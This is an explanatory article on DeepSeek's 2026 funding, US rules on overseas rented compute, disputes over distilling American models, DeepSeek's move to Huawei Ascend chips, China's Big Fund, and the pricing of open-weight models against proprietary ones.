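The second round tripled the total DeepSeek had raised, but the price of this server also roughly tripled between April and November, if the quotes are typical. Both rounds together would therefore buy about 7,300 servers at the prices quoted in November, about the same number that the first round alone would have bought at April's price.

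The Post's prices may not be typical. They are far above the Financial Times's, and a seller's opening offer to a stranger in a market is a poor guide to what a large company pays. But buying thousands of smuggled servers would push the price up further. Buyers also go without Nvidia's support, and many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions, according to The Standard.

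Renting servers inside China avoids some of this, but the rented machines come from the same limited stock. In April, a one-year contract for a B300 server cost up to 190,000 yuan a month, or 2.3 million yuan a year, a third of the purchase price.

When the supply of chips is nearly fixed, extra money mainly affects who gets them. DeepSeek can now outbid most Chinese start-ups, so the financing may improve its position against Moonshot and Z.ai more than China's position against the United States. Liang seems to think China would benefit from this concentration. In The Low Down's translation, he says the country has far too many companies building models, its resources are spread thin, and only three or four companies will remain in serious competition.

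### The rule on rented chips

Until November, a Chinese lab could rent Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre instead of paying smugglers for them, since the chips never entered China. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of that route. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the rule as the first of these controls to cover the remote supply of computing power as well as chip shipments.

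Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know gives, or will give, a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of compute. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is close to the 750 H100s that Reuters reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A B300 performs 14,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and scores 56,000, so 27 B300 servers exceed the limit. DeepSeek reportedly already has more than 25 times the limit.

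The rule covers the obvious ways around it. It treats linked data centres as one. It also applies to renting through an intermediary and to customers that train models for a Chinese company, as the law firm Katten notes in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre will not disclose enough about its customers, the supplier must assume that the restrictions apply. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

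The Commerce Department will consider licence applications under the overseas computing rule case by case, and some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule is therefore not a ban, and how much compute it removes depends on how many licences the department grants.

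Moonshot has the most to lose. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that it rents compute to train its models and prefers overseas providers. If it lost all access, it would expect the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until around mid-2027. The Information reported that Moonshot had already abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

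Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba relied more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, some of which combine Nvidia chips with domestic ones. DeepSeek has been working with Huawei and may therefore lose less of its current compute. The rule still hurts its plans, because renting abroad was the quickest legal way to spend 156.5 billion yuan on access to advanced Nvidia chips at close to the world price.

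### Data that takes time to make

Post-training needs examples written or graded by skilled people, such as a correct fix for a faulty program or a judgement about which of two answers is better. Liang gave investors two explanations for DeepSeek's shortage of such data. He first said the lab could not afford as much high-quality labelling as American companies, because experts cost no less in China, and that half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves. Two questions later he said the shortage had little to do with capital, because DeepSeek already had enough money to expand as fast as possible and was limited by time.

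Liang's statements could both be true if he meant that money had been the constraint until then and time would be the constraint afterward. He said Chinese labs had worked seriously on this for only about six months, while OpenAI and Anthropic had started earlier. A lab has to find the right experts, work out what to ask them, and check the results before it can usefully pay for more. Liang expected Chinese labs to have the problem fairly well under control within a year.

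If he was right, the second round can do little to improve labelling, because DeepSeek already had enough money for it before the round began. DeepSeek could still pay specialists to do the labelling its researchers now do, which would free some of its best people for research.

### Distillation and the dispute over it

A lab can also get examples from a stronger model. In distillation, developers send questions to a "teacher" model, keep its good answers, and train a "student" on them. Training adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's text more probable. In symbols, it reduces

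L = −Σ log p(tᵢ | question, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where the t's are the successive tokens of the teacher's answer and p is the probability that the student gives to each one. In the fuller form, which labs use on their own models, the student also learns what probability the teacher gave to every other possible token. Customers of a proprietary model normally see only the finished answer.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a typical example in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's models. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, describes this project and several like it. A former Alibaba engineer told the reporters that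 the method appealed to teams short of compute because they could reuse the answer to one expensive query many times.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic said the same month that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot.

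US Commerce Department officials had raised distillation with Chinese officials at a meeting in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete promises. Distillation itself is not illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, so the complaint is mainly about breach of contract and possibly theft of intellectual property. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

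The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The amount of data involved suggests that distillation matters mostly in post-training. If each of Anthropic's 200 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 400 billion tokens, about 1% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro, and several companies shared them. Still, a small amount of well-chosen data can greatly improve a model in post-training, which is why labs pay experts for it.

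American labs' new defences offer a rough test of how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. Anthropic detects and blocks suspicious use, and labs hide more of their models' reasoning so that other models have less to copy. One person told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason Z.ai's GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release. Another said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. According to Tom's Hardware, The Information reported that DeepSeek is struggling with the same problem. If these accounts are accurate, Chinese labs depend on distillation to some extent, but a delay of weeks or months does not show that it was the main cause of their progress.

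DeepSeek cannot easily buy its way past these defences. It could pay experts to write the examples it can no longer copy, but that would run into the shortage of time that Liang described. Distillation also works only on models that a lab can query, and DeepSeek had no legitimate way to query Mythos in April, when it was unreleased. A lab that relied on copying would remain behind such a model for at least as long as it stayed private.

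Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told VOA that anti-distillation measures would probably affect some Chinese labs sooner than limits on remote compute would. Anti-distillation measures interfere with post-training for intermediate releases, he said, while limits on remote compute would affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

### Could DeepSeek manage with less?

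DeepSeek's record is the best argument against judging it by its budget. V4-Pro uses about 3% of its parameters for each token, so training it took about 3% of the computation that a model of the same size would need if it used all of them. Such a model would probably be more capable, so the real saving is smaller. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had a lasting cost advantage because American labs don't have to economise and so never learn how.

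DeepSeek's prices seem to support Liang. When the first round closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost about 11 times as much as V4 Pro for input and 35 times as much for output, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. But a lab can sell below cost while its investors' money lasts. In August DeepSeek announced a "significant price increase", with higher charges during weekday working hours, according to City News Service's *DeepSeek Hikes API Price Amid Rising Demand, Seeks US$7.4b Funding*. Higher charges at busy times normally mean that a company is short of capacity.

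The minutes' claim of comparable results with a twentieth of the compute should also be read cautiously, because Liang reportedly put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind. Matching a level that others reached a year earlier takes much less compute than reaching it first, since the follower knows the goal is possible and can learn from published methods and the leaders' output. DeepSeek would lose part of this efficiency advantage if it caught up and had to develop new methods itself.

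American labs can copy DeepSeek too, because it publishes its weights and describes its methods. A lab with 20 times the compute can apply the same savings to a much larger model. American labs also find their own savings. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, without reducing profit margins.

An analyst quoted by Global Times expects most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion parameters in 2027. If DeepSeek trained a model that size on the same amount of data as V4-Pro, with the same 3% of parameters active, pre-training would take three to five times as much compute as V4-Pro's, or six to ten weeks on 20,000 H100s. DeepSeek can afford that even at Chinese prices. But the model would have 150 to 250 billion active parameters, still less than a third of what Liang reportedly thought the largest models had in May 2026.

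## Technological self-reliance and the record of state funds

DeepSeek can now afford far more Nvidia chips than it can lawfully buy, so the value of its new funding depends partly on chips made in China. The state's investment in the lab also stems from China's dependence on foreign chips. The National AI Fund's main backer, the Big Fund, exists to reduce that dependence.

Technological self-reliance is China's policy aim of making critical technology without inputs that a foreign government can cut off. It differs from technological leadership. Nvidia leads the world in AI chips but depends on factories in Taiwan to make them. Self-reliance also differs from domestic ownership. SMIC is a Chinese company, but it equipped its most advanced production lines largely with American, Dutch and Japanese machines, and those countries' governments now restrict sales of such equipment to China.

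### Five layers of dependence

A Chinese lab can be self-reliant in one part of its supply chain and dependent in another.

| Layer | What DeepSeek relies on | Foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | The machines SMIC uses to make Huawei's chips | American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers |
| Chips | Huawei's Ascend for part of its inference, Nvidia for the hardest training | Nvidia |
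| Chip software | Nvidia's CUDA, Huawei's CANN and the open-source language TileLang | CUDA, wherever DeepSeek uses Nvidia chips |
| Models | Its own | American models, to the extent that DeepSeek distils them |
| Capital | Liang and Chinese investors | None known |

DeepSeek's dependence on foreign inputs is greatest at the top of the table, and there is none at the bottom. A state fund that buys DeepSeek's shares gives the lab more capital, the one input it could already get in China. The purchase can make China more self-reliant only if the money, or the influence that comes with it, changes which chips and software DeepSeek uses.

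### What already runs on Huawei's chips

When DeepSeek launched V4 in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model to run inference on Huawei's Ascend 950PR, according to the Financial Times. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek had also used Ascend chips to train V4. Shares in SMIC, which makes the chips for Huawei, rose 10% in Hong Kong on the day of the launch.

Fortune probably confused inference with training. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, describes testing one technique on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The technique lets chips exchange data while they calculate, and it made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. Testing this technique is much less than training a whole model on Ascend, and DeepSeek published only the Nvidia version of the code. In October the Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint said that DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia for its most complex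 training but was moving more of the work to domestic chips.

The evidence on inference is now much stronger. On 1 December DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its customers, in a version that supports both Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and one recent generation of Nvidia chips. Chu (2026) reported in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, for the state-owned Global Times, that V4.1 Flash was already serving large numbers of users on the Huawei chips. DeepSeek put revenue per chip at 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices.

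A chip must earn 118 yuan an hour only when it is busy. If the 16,000 chips that Huawei reportedly allocated to DeepSeek each earned that much every hour of the year, they would bring in 16.5 billion yuan, nearly two and a half times the $1 billion of annualised revenue that Liang reported in September. DeepSeek must therefore have been using far fewer Ascend chips for paying customers, or its chips must have been idle much of the time.

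### Why training is harder to move

Training needs much more memory than inference. If V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take one byte each, they fill 1.6 terabytes, or the memory of 25 chips with 64 gigabytes each. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because it also stores the latest adjustment to each parameter and running averages of earlier ones. That comes to 25.6 terabytes, or 400 chips, before counting the data that passes through the model. DeepSeek's own method needs somewhat less.

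Training also requires thousands of chips to work on a single copy of the model for weeks, combining their results at every step, so one slow or faulty chip can hold up all the rest. When a lab serves customers, it can run many separate copies, and if one crashes, the others keep running. During training, the chips must also run the calculation backwards to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes additional software.

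The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, a research institute in southern China, measured these difficulties when it post-trained V4-Pro on Huawei's older Ascend 910C chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) divides the time for one training step into four parts:

T(step) = T(computation) + T(communication) + T(bubble) + T(idle)

Communication here means only data exchanges that do not overlap with computation. The "bubble" is the time chips spend waiting for those handling an earlier or later part of the model, and idle time covers other stalls. Before the team improved the system, communication of all kinds took up 52% of the chips' measured working time. About a quarter of the rest went to sparse attention, the part of DeepSeek's model that selects which earlier tokens to consult. During those calculations, the chips spent most of their time moving data, and their arithmetic units were largely idle.

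At first the chips achieved 11.67% of their theoretical peak speed on useful work. The team raised this to 34.22% by dividing the work among the chips differently and rewriting the slowest programs, partly with an AI agent built for the purpose. A well-run job on Nvidia's H100 achieves about 40%, which is not much higher.

The result shows that Ascend chips can train a model of this size efficiently once engineers have adapted the software, but not that they can produce one from scratch. The institute started from DeepSeek's finished weights and built a set of 10,000 worked examples in operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport, whereas DeepSeek's pre-training used 33 trillion tokens. In *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, James (2026) described what was probably the same project and put the cluster at 1,000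 chips, a small fraction of what DeepSeek uses. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) wrote at the time that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at inference but were struggling with training.

DeepSeek may have experienced this itself. It could not reliably train R2, a planned successor to R1, on Huawei's chips, according to daily.dev's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns DeepSeek running on Huawei chips*. The article only summarizes other coverage, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what the Shenzhen team found.

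Moving inference to Huawei's chips is not easy either. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two versions of V4-Flash on 16 older Ascend chips. Yu had to make 12 corrections to Huawei's version of a popular inference program and turn off several features that would have made it faster. One fault silently corrupted the model's output. After the repairs, the version that could read images matched or beat the reference version on two tests. A smaller lab's experience would probably be closer to Yu's than to DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek has newer chips, its own software and help from Huawei's engineers.

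### CUDA, CANN and TileLang

An AI model runs on a chip through kernels, small programs that each perform an operation such as multiplying two tables of numbers. CUDA is Nvidia's collection of tools and ready-made kernels. Developers have built on it for almost two decades, and it works only with Nvidia's chips. A lab that switches to another company's chips must therefore replace or rewrite much of its software, which is a large part of why customers stay with Nvidia.

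CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. It includes a library of operations, a compiler that turns a model into instructions for the chip, and software for communication between chips. Yu found that its library covers fewer operations and features than CUDA's. When a suitable kernel is missing, the program uses a slower method or crashes.

TileLang, an open-source programming language, lets programmers avoid some of this work. They describe a calculation as operations on tiles, which are blocks of data small enough to fit in a chip's fastest memory, and a compiler translates the description into code for a particular make of chip. The original paper, *TileLang* (2025), covers Nvidia and AMD chips among others. DeepSeek used the language to combine most of the hundreds of small operations in V4 into fewer, faster kernels.

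DeepSeek developed TileLang-based tools and libraries for Ascend with Huawei's support and released them on 30 September 2026. The two companies had also worked on a "supernode" that links 128 Ascend 950 chips so that they work almost as one machine, according to NDTV Profit's *China's DeepSeek Teams Up With Huawei To Advance Ascend Chip Infra*. DeepSeek called for an "independent and self-controlled" software ecosystem and described TileLang as simpler to use than CUDA.

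But Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) notes that TileLang still supports Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips, and that the release did not displace CUDA. If a portable language lets DeepSeek move a model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's with little effort, DeepSeek can also move it back, or on to another Chinese chipmaker's. That is good for DeepSeek and for self-reliance in general, but it ties customers to Huawei less closely than CUDA ties them to Nvidia.

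### Sixteen thousand chips and a plan for V5

According to ChinaTalk's reading of the leaked minutes, Huawei allocated 16,000 Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek and sold more to larger internet companies. Liang reportedly said those companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He said the main reason for buying from Huawei was to support a domestic hardware ecosystem.

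By peak speed on 8-bit numbers, 16,000 of these chips equal about 8,000 H100s, or 40% of the stock Liang reportedly described in May. Investors had doubts about using such chips for training and asked about that more than anything else.

Liang has since committed more firmly to domestic chips. In September he told investors that training on them was one of DeepSeek's biggest strategic bets and had to succeed, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training*. He expected Huawei's chips to catch up with Nvidia's within a few years. Huawei was to deliver the chips between the last quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027.

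The same article cites a Chinese media estimate that training a model with 2 trillion parameters would take about 30,000 H100s or 30,000 Huawei Ascend 950-series chips. The estimate treats the chips as equivalent, although the H100 has about twice the peak speed on 8-bit numbers. If peak speed is the better guide, DeepSeek would need closer to 60,000 Huawei chips, and more if they run less efficiently than H100s.

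In November the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek planned to train its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, described the chips as the core of the training hardware, which leaves room for using Nvidia's chips as well. The plan goes further than the earlier one, which was to keep Nvidia's chips for training. V5 will be a much better test of self-reliance than V4 was, especially if DeepSeek does all the pre-training on Ascend.

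Chip supply could still delay the plan. Huawei overtook Nvidia in AI chip sales within China this year, the Financial Times reported in May, but China's total output was a fraction of America's and its chips were at least two generations behind. Huawei can have more chips made only if SMIC expands its most advanced production, which requires equipment that foreign governments restrict. So when DeepSeek replaces Nvidia chips with Huawei's Ascend chips, it avoids US chip controls but still depends indirectly on foreign chipmaking equipment.

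### Why a chip fund would want a model lab

The Big Fund had invested overwhelmingly in the chip industry. TNW's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* said in May that leading the round would be by far the largest extension of the fund's mandate. It interpreted the plan as a change of strategy in which the state would finance labs that could build strong models without advanced chips if China could not get enough of them.

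Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, offers a different explanation in The Wire China, comparing the Chinese state to a large technology company that invests in other businesses to strengthen its own platform. Alibaba, for example, has paid for some of its stakes in AI labs with cloud computing credits, which tie the labs to its data centres. Similarly, a state that owns shares in chip companies can buy into a lab whose models create demand for Chinese chips. This reading is more plausible because the National AI Fund's capital came from the Big Fund.

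A leading lab can help a chipmaker in two ways. As a customer, it runs heavy workloads that expose faults, and its success persuades others to buy. It can also advise on design, because it knows what future models will need. DeepSeek published advice of this kind with V4. When a model spreads its calculations over many chips, communication costs no extra time as long as

C / B ≤ V(comp) / V(comm)

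where C is a chip's computing speed, B is the speed of its connections to other chips, V(comp) is the number of operations to perform and V(comm) is the number of bytes to send. DeepSeek calculated the right-hand side as 6,144 operations per byte for V4-Pro. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second therefore needs connections of about 163 gigabytes a second, and anything faster gains little for this part of the model. DeepSeek urged chip designers to aim for such a balance, since faster connections take up space on the chip. Huawei can use this advice, but so can Nvidia, because DeepSeek addressed it to hardware makers in general and published it for everyone.

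Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a podcast in the spring that the day DeepSeek comes out on Huawei first would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States. He reasoned that developers around the world might then build models that run best on non-American hardware. Huang had a commercial reason to say this, since Nvidia would profit if Washington let it sell more chips to China. But his account of how customers become tied to a chip is sound, and Nvidia's CUDA software helped the company in the same way.

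The outcome Huang feared has not yet happened. V4 supported Huawei's chips at launch, but DeepSeek publicly released its fast communication code only for Nvidia's. DeepInfer supports both companies' chips. Developers abroad also have little reason to choose Huawei if it cannot make enough chips for its customers at home. The situation would be much closer to what Huang described if DeepSeek trained V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips and released it with better support for them than for Nvidia's.

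### Whether this needed state shares

DeepSeek and Huawei were working together before the state owned any part of the lab. V4 came out on 24 April, about seven weeks before the first funding round closed, and DeepSeek must have adapted it to Huawei's Ascend chips before that. By the late summer of 2025, the newsletter Geopolitechs had described a growing belief in China that its AI companies were entering a phase of joint software and hardware development, but expressed doubt that DeepSeek had decided to commit fully to domestic chips.

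The cooperation became closer after June. DeepSeek released the Ascend tools in September and DeepInfer in December, and reports of the V5 plan appeared between the two releases. The state's investment might have encouraged this, but there are other good explanations. Nvidia chips became more expensive and harder to get during 2026, Huawei's newer chips arrived, and the funding rounds gave DeepSeek the cash to order them, whether that cash came from Tencent or a state fund.

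Shares could become more important if Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its best chips in China again, because DeepSeek would be tempted to buy them and a shareholder that cared about Huawei could object. The National AI Fund's stake of roughly 0.4% would not be enough to block the purchase. An unconfirmed Chinese report said that the fund may vote on matters of computing power. If true, this fits the theory of a chip fund's interest better than anything else known about the deal.

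Beijing also has more direct ways to create demand for Chinese chips. It can tell state-owned companies what to buy, refuse imports, or offer cheap electricity to data centres that use domestic hardware. These measures affect every lab at once, whereas a stake in DeepSeek affects only one lab, which was already willing to buy Chinese chips.

### The Big Fund's record

China set up the Big Fund in 2014 and raised about 139 billion yuan for its first phase, 204 billion for the second in 2019, and 344 billion ($47 billion) for the third in 2024. The money for the third phase came from the finance ministry, local governments and state-owned banks. According to the Financial Times, this phase is meant to invest in equipment and materials. China remains most dependent on foreign suppliers in those two areas. By May 2026 the three phases had invested more than $50 billion, according to TNW.

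Of the Big Fund's investments, SMIC matters most to DeepSeek. The fund helped pay for SMIC's advanced production lines, and SMIC now makes the Ascend chips. The policy succeeded in promoting self-reliance, because DeepSeek would otherwise have had no comparable domestic chip to adopt, but it has so far failed to make China a leader, since the chips are still generations behind. The fund was also only partly responsible for SMIC's progress. SMIC was already 14 years old when the fund began, and US export controls later gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from SMIC.

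Yangtze Memory is now China's leading maker of memory chips. Tsinghua Unigroup, a technology group part-owned by Tsinghua University, set it up in 2016 with the Big Fund and Hubei province. Yangtze Memory became good enough to worry foreign competitors, and the US government put it on a trade blacklist in 2022. Unigroup borrowed too much, defaulted on its bonds in 2020 and went through a court-supervised restructuring. A Chinese court convicted Unigroup's former chairman of corruption in 2025.

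In 2022 China's anti-corruption authorities opened investigations into the Big Fund's president and a former head of the company that manages the fund. The cases suggest that a few officials had great discretion over very large sums and too little supervision. They do not show how much money the fund lost. Calculating that would require the cost and present value of every investment, including the failures.

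Zhang argues in The Wire China that American critics who cite this corruption and waste overlook China's newer strategy of building an ecosystem. But an investment that fits a sensible strategy can still be bad or corrupt. She offers no evidence that the National AI Fund chooses or supervises its investments better than the Big Fund did, and both funds got their capital from the same place. The DeepSeek investment is less worrying in this respect because private investors were paying the same price.

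### What studies of state venture funds found

Most state investment in Chinese AI goes to companies much smaller than DeepSeek. The median Chinese AI deal, with or without state money, was $7.4 million in 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Fortune. PitchBook counted more than 140 state-linked deals in 2025, but that count doesn't measure how well the state invests. PitchBook analyst Kaidi Gao told Fortune that the state recognises it can't match Nvidia, so it puts money into fields it can more easily address, such as semiconductors and computing infrastructure.

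In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) combined two investment databases with China's company registry and identified 1,863 government funds with total capital of $912 billion. About 82% of the funds' investments went into other funds, so the researchers traced the money through up to four layers of ownership. They found that government funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023, in more than 20,000 transactions.

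These numbers differ so much from PitchBook's because they measure different things. Beraja and colleagues include indirect investments, which account for about four-fifths of the AI transactions. They also count a firm as AI if its registered business description contains any term on a list that includes "big data", "robotics" and "automation". That gave them 1.4 million AI firms, very few of which resemble DeepSeek.

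To compare the firms, the study used each one's number of major AI software products. In simplified form, its regression is

software = a + b₁ × government + b₂ × private + controls

where "government" and "private" equal one if a fund of that kind invested in the firm and zero if not. The controls account for the year and province in which the firm started. The coefficients b₁ and b₂ show how far funded firms differed from otherwise similar firms that got no venture capital.

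| Difference from firms without venture capital | Government funds | Private funds |
|---|---|---|
| Products before investment | +1.1 | +3.1 |
| Products by 2023 | +7.4 | +17.6 |
| Products by 2023, allowing for age and earlier output | +6.3 | +14.4 |
| Growth in products, with the same allowance | +507 points | +380 points |

Government funds chose firms with a weaker record, and those firms then grew faster in percentage terms. The economists consider this hard to reconcile with the view that state investment is mostly waste or favouritism. But the percentages make the government funds look better because their firms started from a lower base. The government-backed firms' lead over unfunded firms grew by about 6 products, while the privately backed firms' lead grew by more than 14.

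The comparison also cannot show that the money caused the growth. Funds look for firms that are about to do well, and may know things about them that are not in the data. Over 4,000 of the firms had both government and private investors, which makes it harder to separate the effects of each. The number of products is also a poor measure of quality, since a lab that released one outstanding model would score lower than a company that released ten mediocre applications.

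The study found that the government invested first in 71% of AI firms that had both government and private investors. Among firms where no private fund had invested before the government did, a private investor was 21 percentage points more likely to follow if a government fund from the firm's own area bought shares directly than if an outside government fund invested through an intermediary. The effect was 23 points for firms with little software to show and 14 points for those with more. Private investors seem to learn something from the government's choice, perhaps that the firm is good or that officials will favour it. Knowing that officials will favour a firm can be valuable to an investor without making the firm any more innovative.

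Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the innovation justifies the cost, and warn of corruption where officials have wide discretion. They also cite research that is less favourable to state funding, including work by Josh Lerner on public money displacing private investment and a field experiment by Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu, which pointed to the risk of political interference in firms' decisions. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford University summary of the study, likewise calls the return on the investment unclear.

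### What carries over to DeepSeek

This evidence suggests that state funds do the most good when they find promising firms that private investors have missed. But DeepSeek was probably the best-known start-up in China, and Tencent and Alibaba were in talks about the first round before anyone reported the Big Fund's interest. Both companies could find out for themselves anything the state could tell them about DeepSeek's technology.

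TNW suggested that the Big Fund's interest had helped raise DeepSeek's valuation, because investors expect a company with state backing to have official protection and access to government customers. The valuation had more than doubled by the time the press reported that the fund might lead the round. But it did not fall when the state's share of the round shrank to 2%, as the valuation in Anhui Korrun's filing was above the $45 billion under discussion in May. Investors may have valued the state's presence, but they evidently did not need the state to lead the round.

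Lerner's concern about displacing private money applies more readily to the second round, when investors were competing to get in. Some of the 28.5 billion yuan from state-owned investors may have replaced private money. DeepSeek raised its target as demand grew, which would have limited this displacement, but it also approved each investor and could have turned some away.

SMIC's history is a poor guide to what state shares can do for DeepSeek. A chip factory costs billions before it sells anything, and its equipment loses value quickly, so few private investors would have paid for one that was years behind its competitors. State money helped SMIC create production that might not otherwise have existed. DeepSeek, by contrast, already had its models, its researchers and more offers of money than it needed. The Big Fund's investment in SMIC years earlier has probably helped DeepSeek more than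 any other state money, because Huawei depends on SMIC's production lines for the Ascend chips that DeepSeek now uses.

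## Cheap open-weight models against proprietary ones

Demand for Chinese chips is one explanation of the state's interest in DeepSeek. While the first funding round was still under negotiation, commentators also attributed that interest to DeepSeek's models being cheap to use and free to download. In mid-May, Tech Times (2026) wrote that the state was "effectively co-signing a bet" that such models could displace mid-tier proprietary ones.

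By October, however, Beijing had proposed export controls on its most advanced AI. Lian Jye Su, a chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought the aim was to better regulate access to Chinese technology, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News.

The idea that China is betting on DeepSeek combines three claims: that open models take business from proprietary ones, that this serves China, and that the state invested in DeepSeek for this purpose. Each claim needs its own evidence, because cheap models could hurt OpenAI without helping China, or help China without the government having planned it.

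### How free weights push prices down

DeepSeek has released all its models since R1 under the MIT licence, as ChinaTalk notes. The licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the models without paying, provided they keep the copyright notice. Any company with enough chips can therefore sell the same models as DeepSeek. When several companies do, customers can move to the cheapest, and the price falls towards the cost of running the model. OpenAI and Anthropic can charge much more than their models cost to run because they decide who may sell them.

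DeepSeek also made V4 cheap to run. A language model stores data about every earlier token and uses it each time it produces a new one, so long texts require a lot of memory and computation. V4 compresses this data and retrieves only the most relevant parts. On a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for the stored data, according to DeepSeek figures in Tech Times.

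Soon after launching V4 Pro in April, DeepSeek cut the model's price by 75% for a limited time, and in May it made the discount permanent. A million output tokens then cost $0.87, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek makes its 75 percent discount permanent* (2026). The article warned that prices per token can mislead, because some models use far more tokens than others for the same task. Artificial Analysis took token use into account and found V4 Pro 12 to 19 times cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagships on the same tasks, according to the Russian article *Цены на DeepSeek резко выросли. Рост достиг 1100%* (2026).

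The permanent discount lasted less than three months. In mid-August DeepSeek raised V4 Pro's output price to $3.96 at busy times of day and $1.98 at other times, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. The busy-hour price is higher than V4 Pro's undiscounted price of $3.48.

To compare what customers would pay, suppose a company wants to summarize 1,000 reports of 10,000 tokens each, with 1,000 tokens per summary. The job takes 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens. The prices for Claude Opus 5 and the yuan prices for V4 Pro come from Global Times' *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization*, and those for V4.1 Flash come from Yotta Labs (2026), a computing company. Doubleword, which runs other companies' models for customers, sells an older DeepSeek model.

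| Model and seller | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, May | $5.00 | $30.00 | $80.00 |
| V4 Pro from DeepSeek, May | $0.435 | $0.87 | $5.22 |
| Claude Opus 5, August | $5.00 | $25.00 | $75.00 |
| V4 Pro from DeepSeek since August, busy hours | $1.32 | $3.96 | $17.16 |
| V4 Pro from DeepSeek since August, other hours | $0.66 | $1.98 | $8.58 |
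| V4.1 Flash from DeepSeek since September, other hours | $0.15 | $0.60 | $2.10 |
| V4 Flash from Doubleword | $0.09 | $0.18 | $1.08 |

Opus 5 costs nearly 36 times as much as V4.1 Flash, but the saving on the whole job is only $73. If an employee who costs $60 an hour needs five minutes to correct a bad summary, each correction costs $5. The saving would disappear if V4.1 Flash produced fifteen more bad summaries per thousand than Opus 5. A better model can therefore be worth 36 times the price when mistakes are expensive, while a cheap one is the better choice for large volumes of simple work.

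American labs' price changes fit this pattern. Global Times, citing the Financial Times and other media, reported in August that they were cutting prices to keep customers who were switching to Chinese models. OpenAI had cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and its mid-range Terra by 20%, and Anthropic had called off a planned increase for Sonnet 5. Luna's output price of $1.20 was slightly below what DeepSeek charged for V4 Flash at busy times. For their top models, OpenAI still charged $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic $50 for Fable 5.

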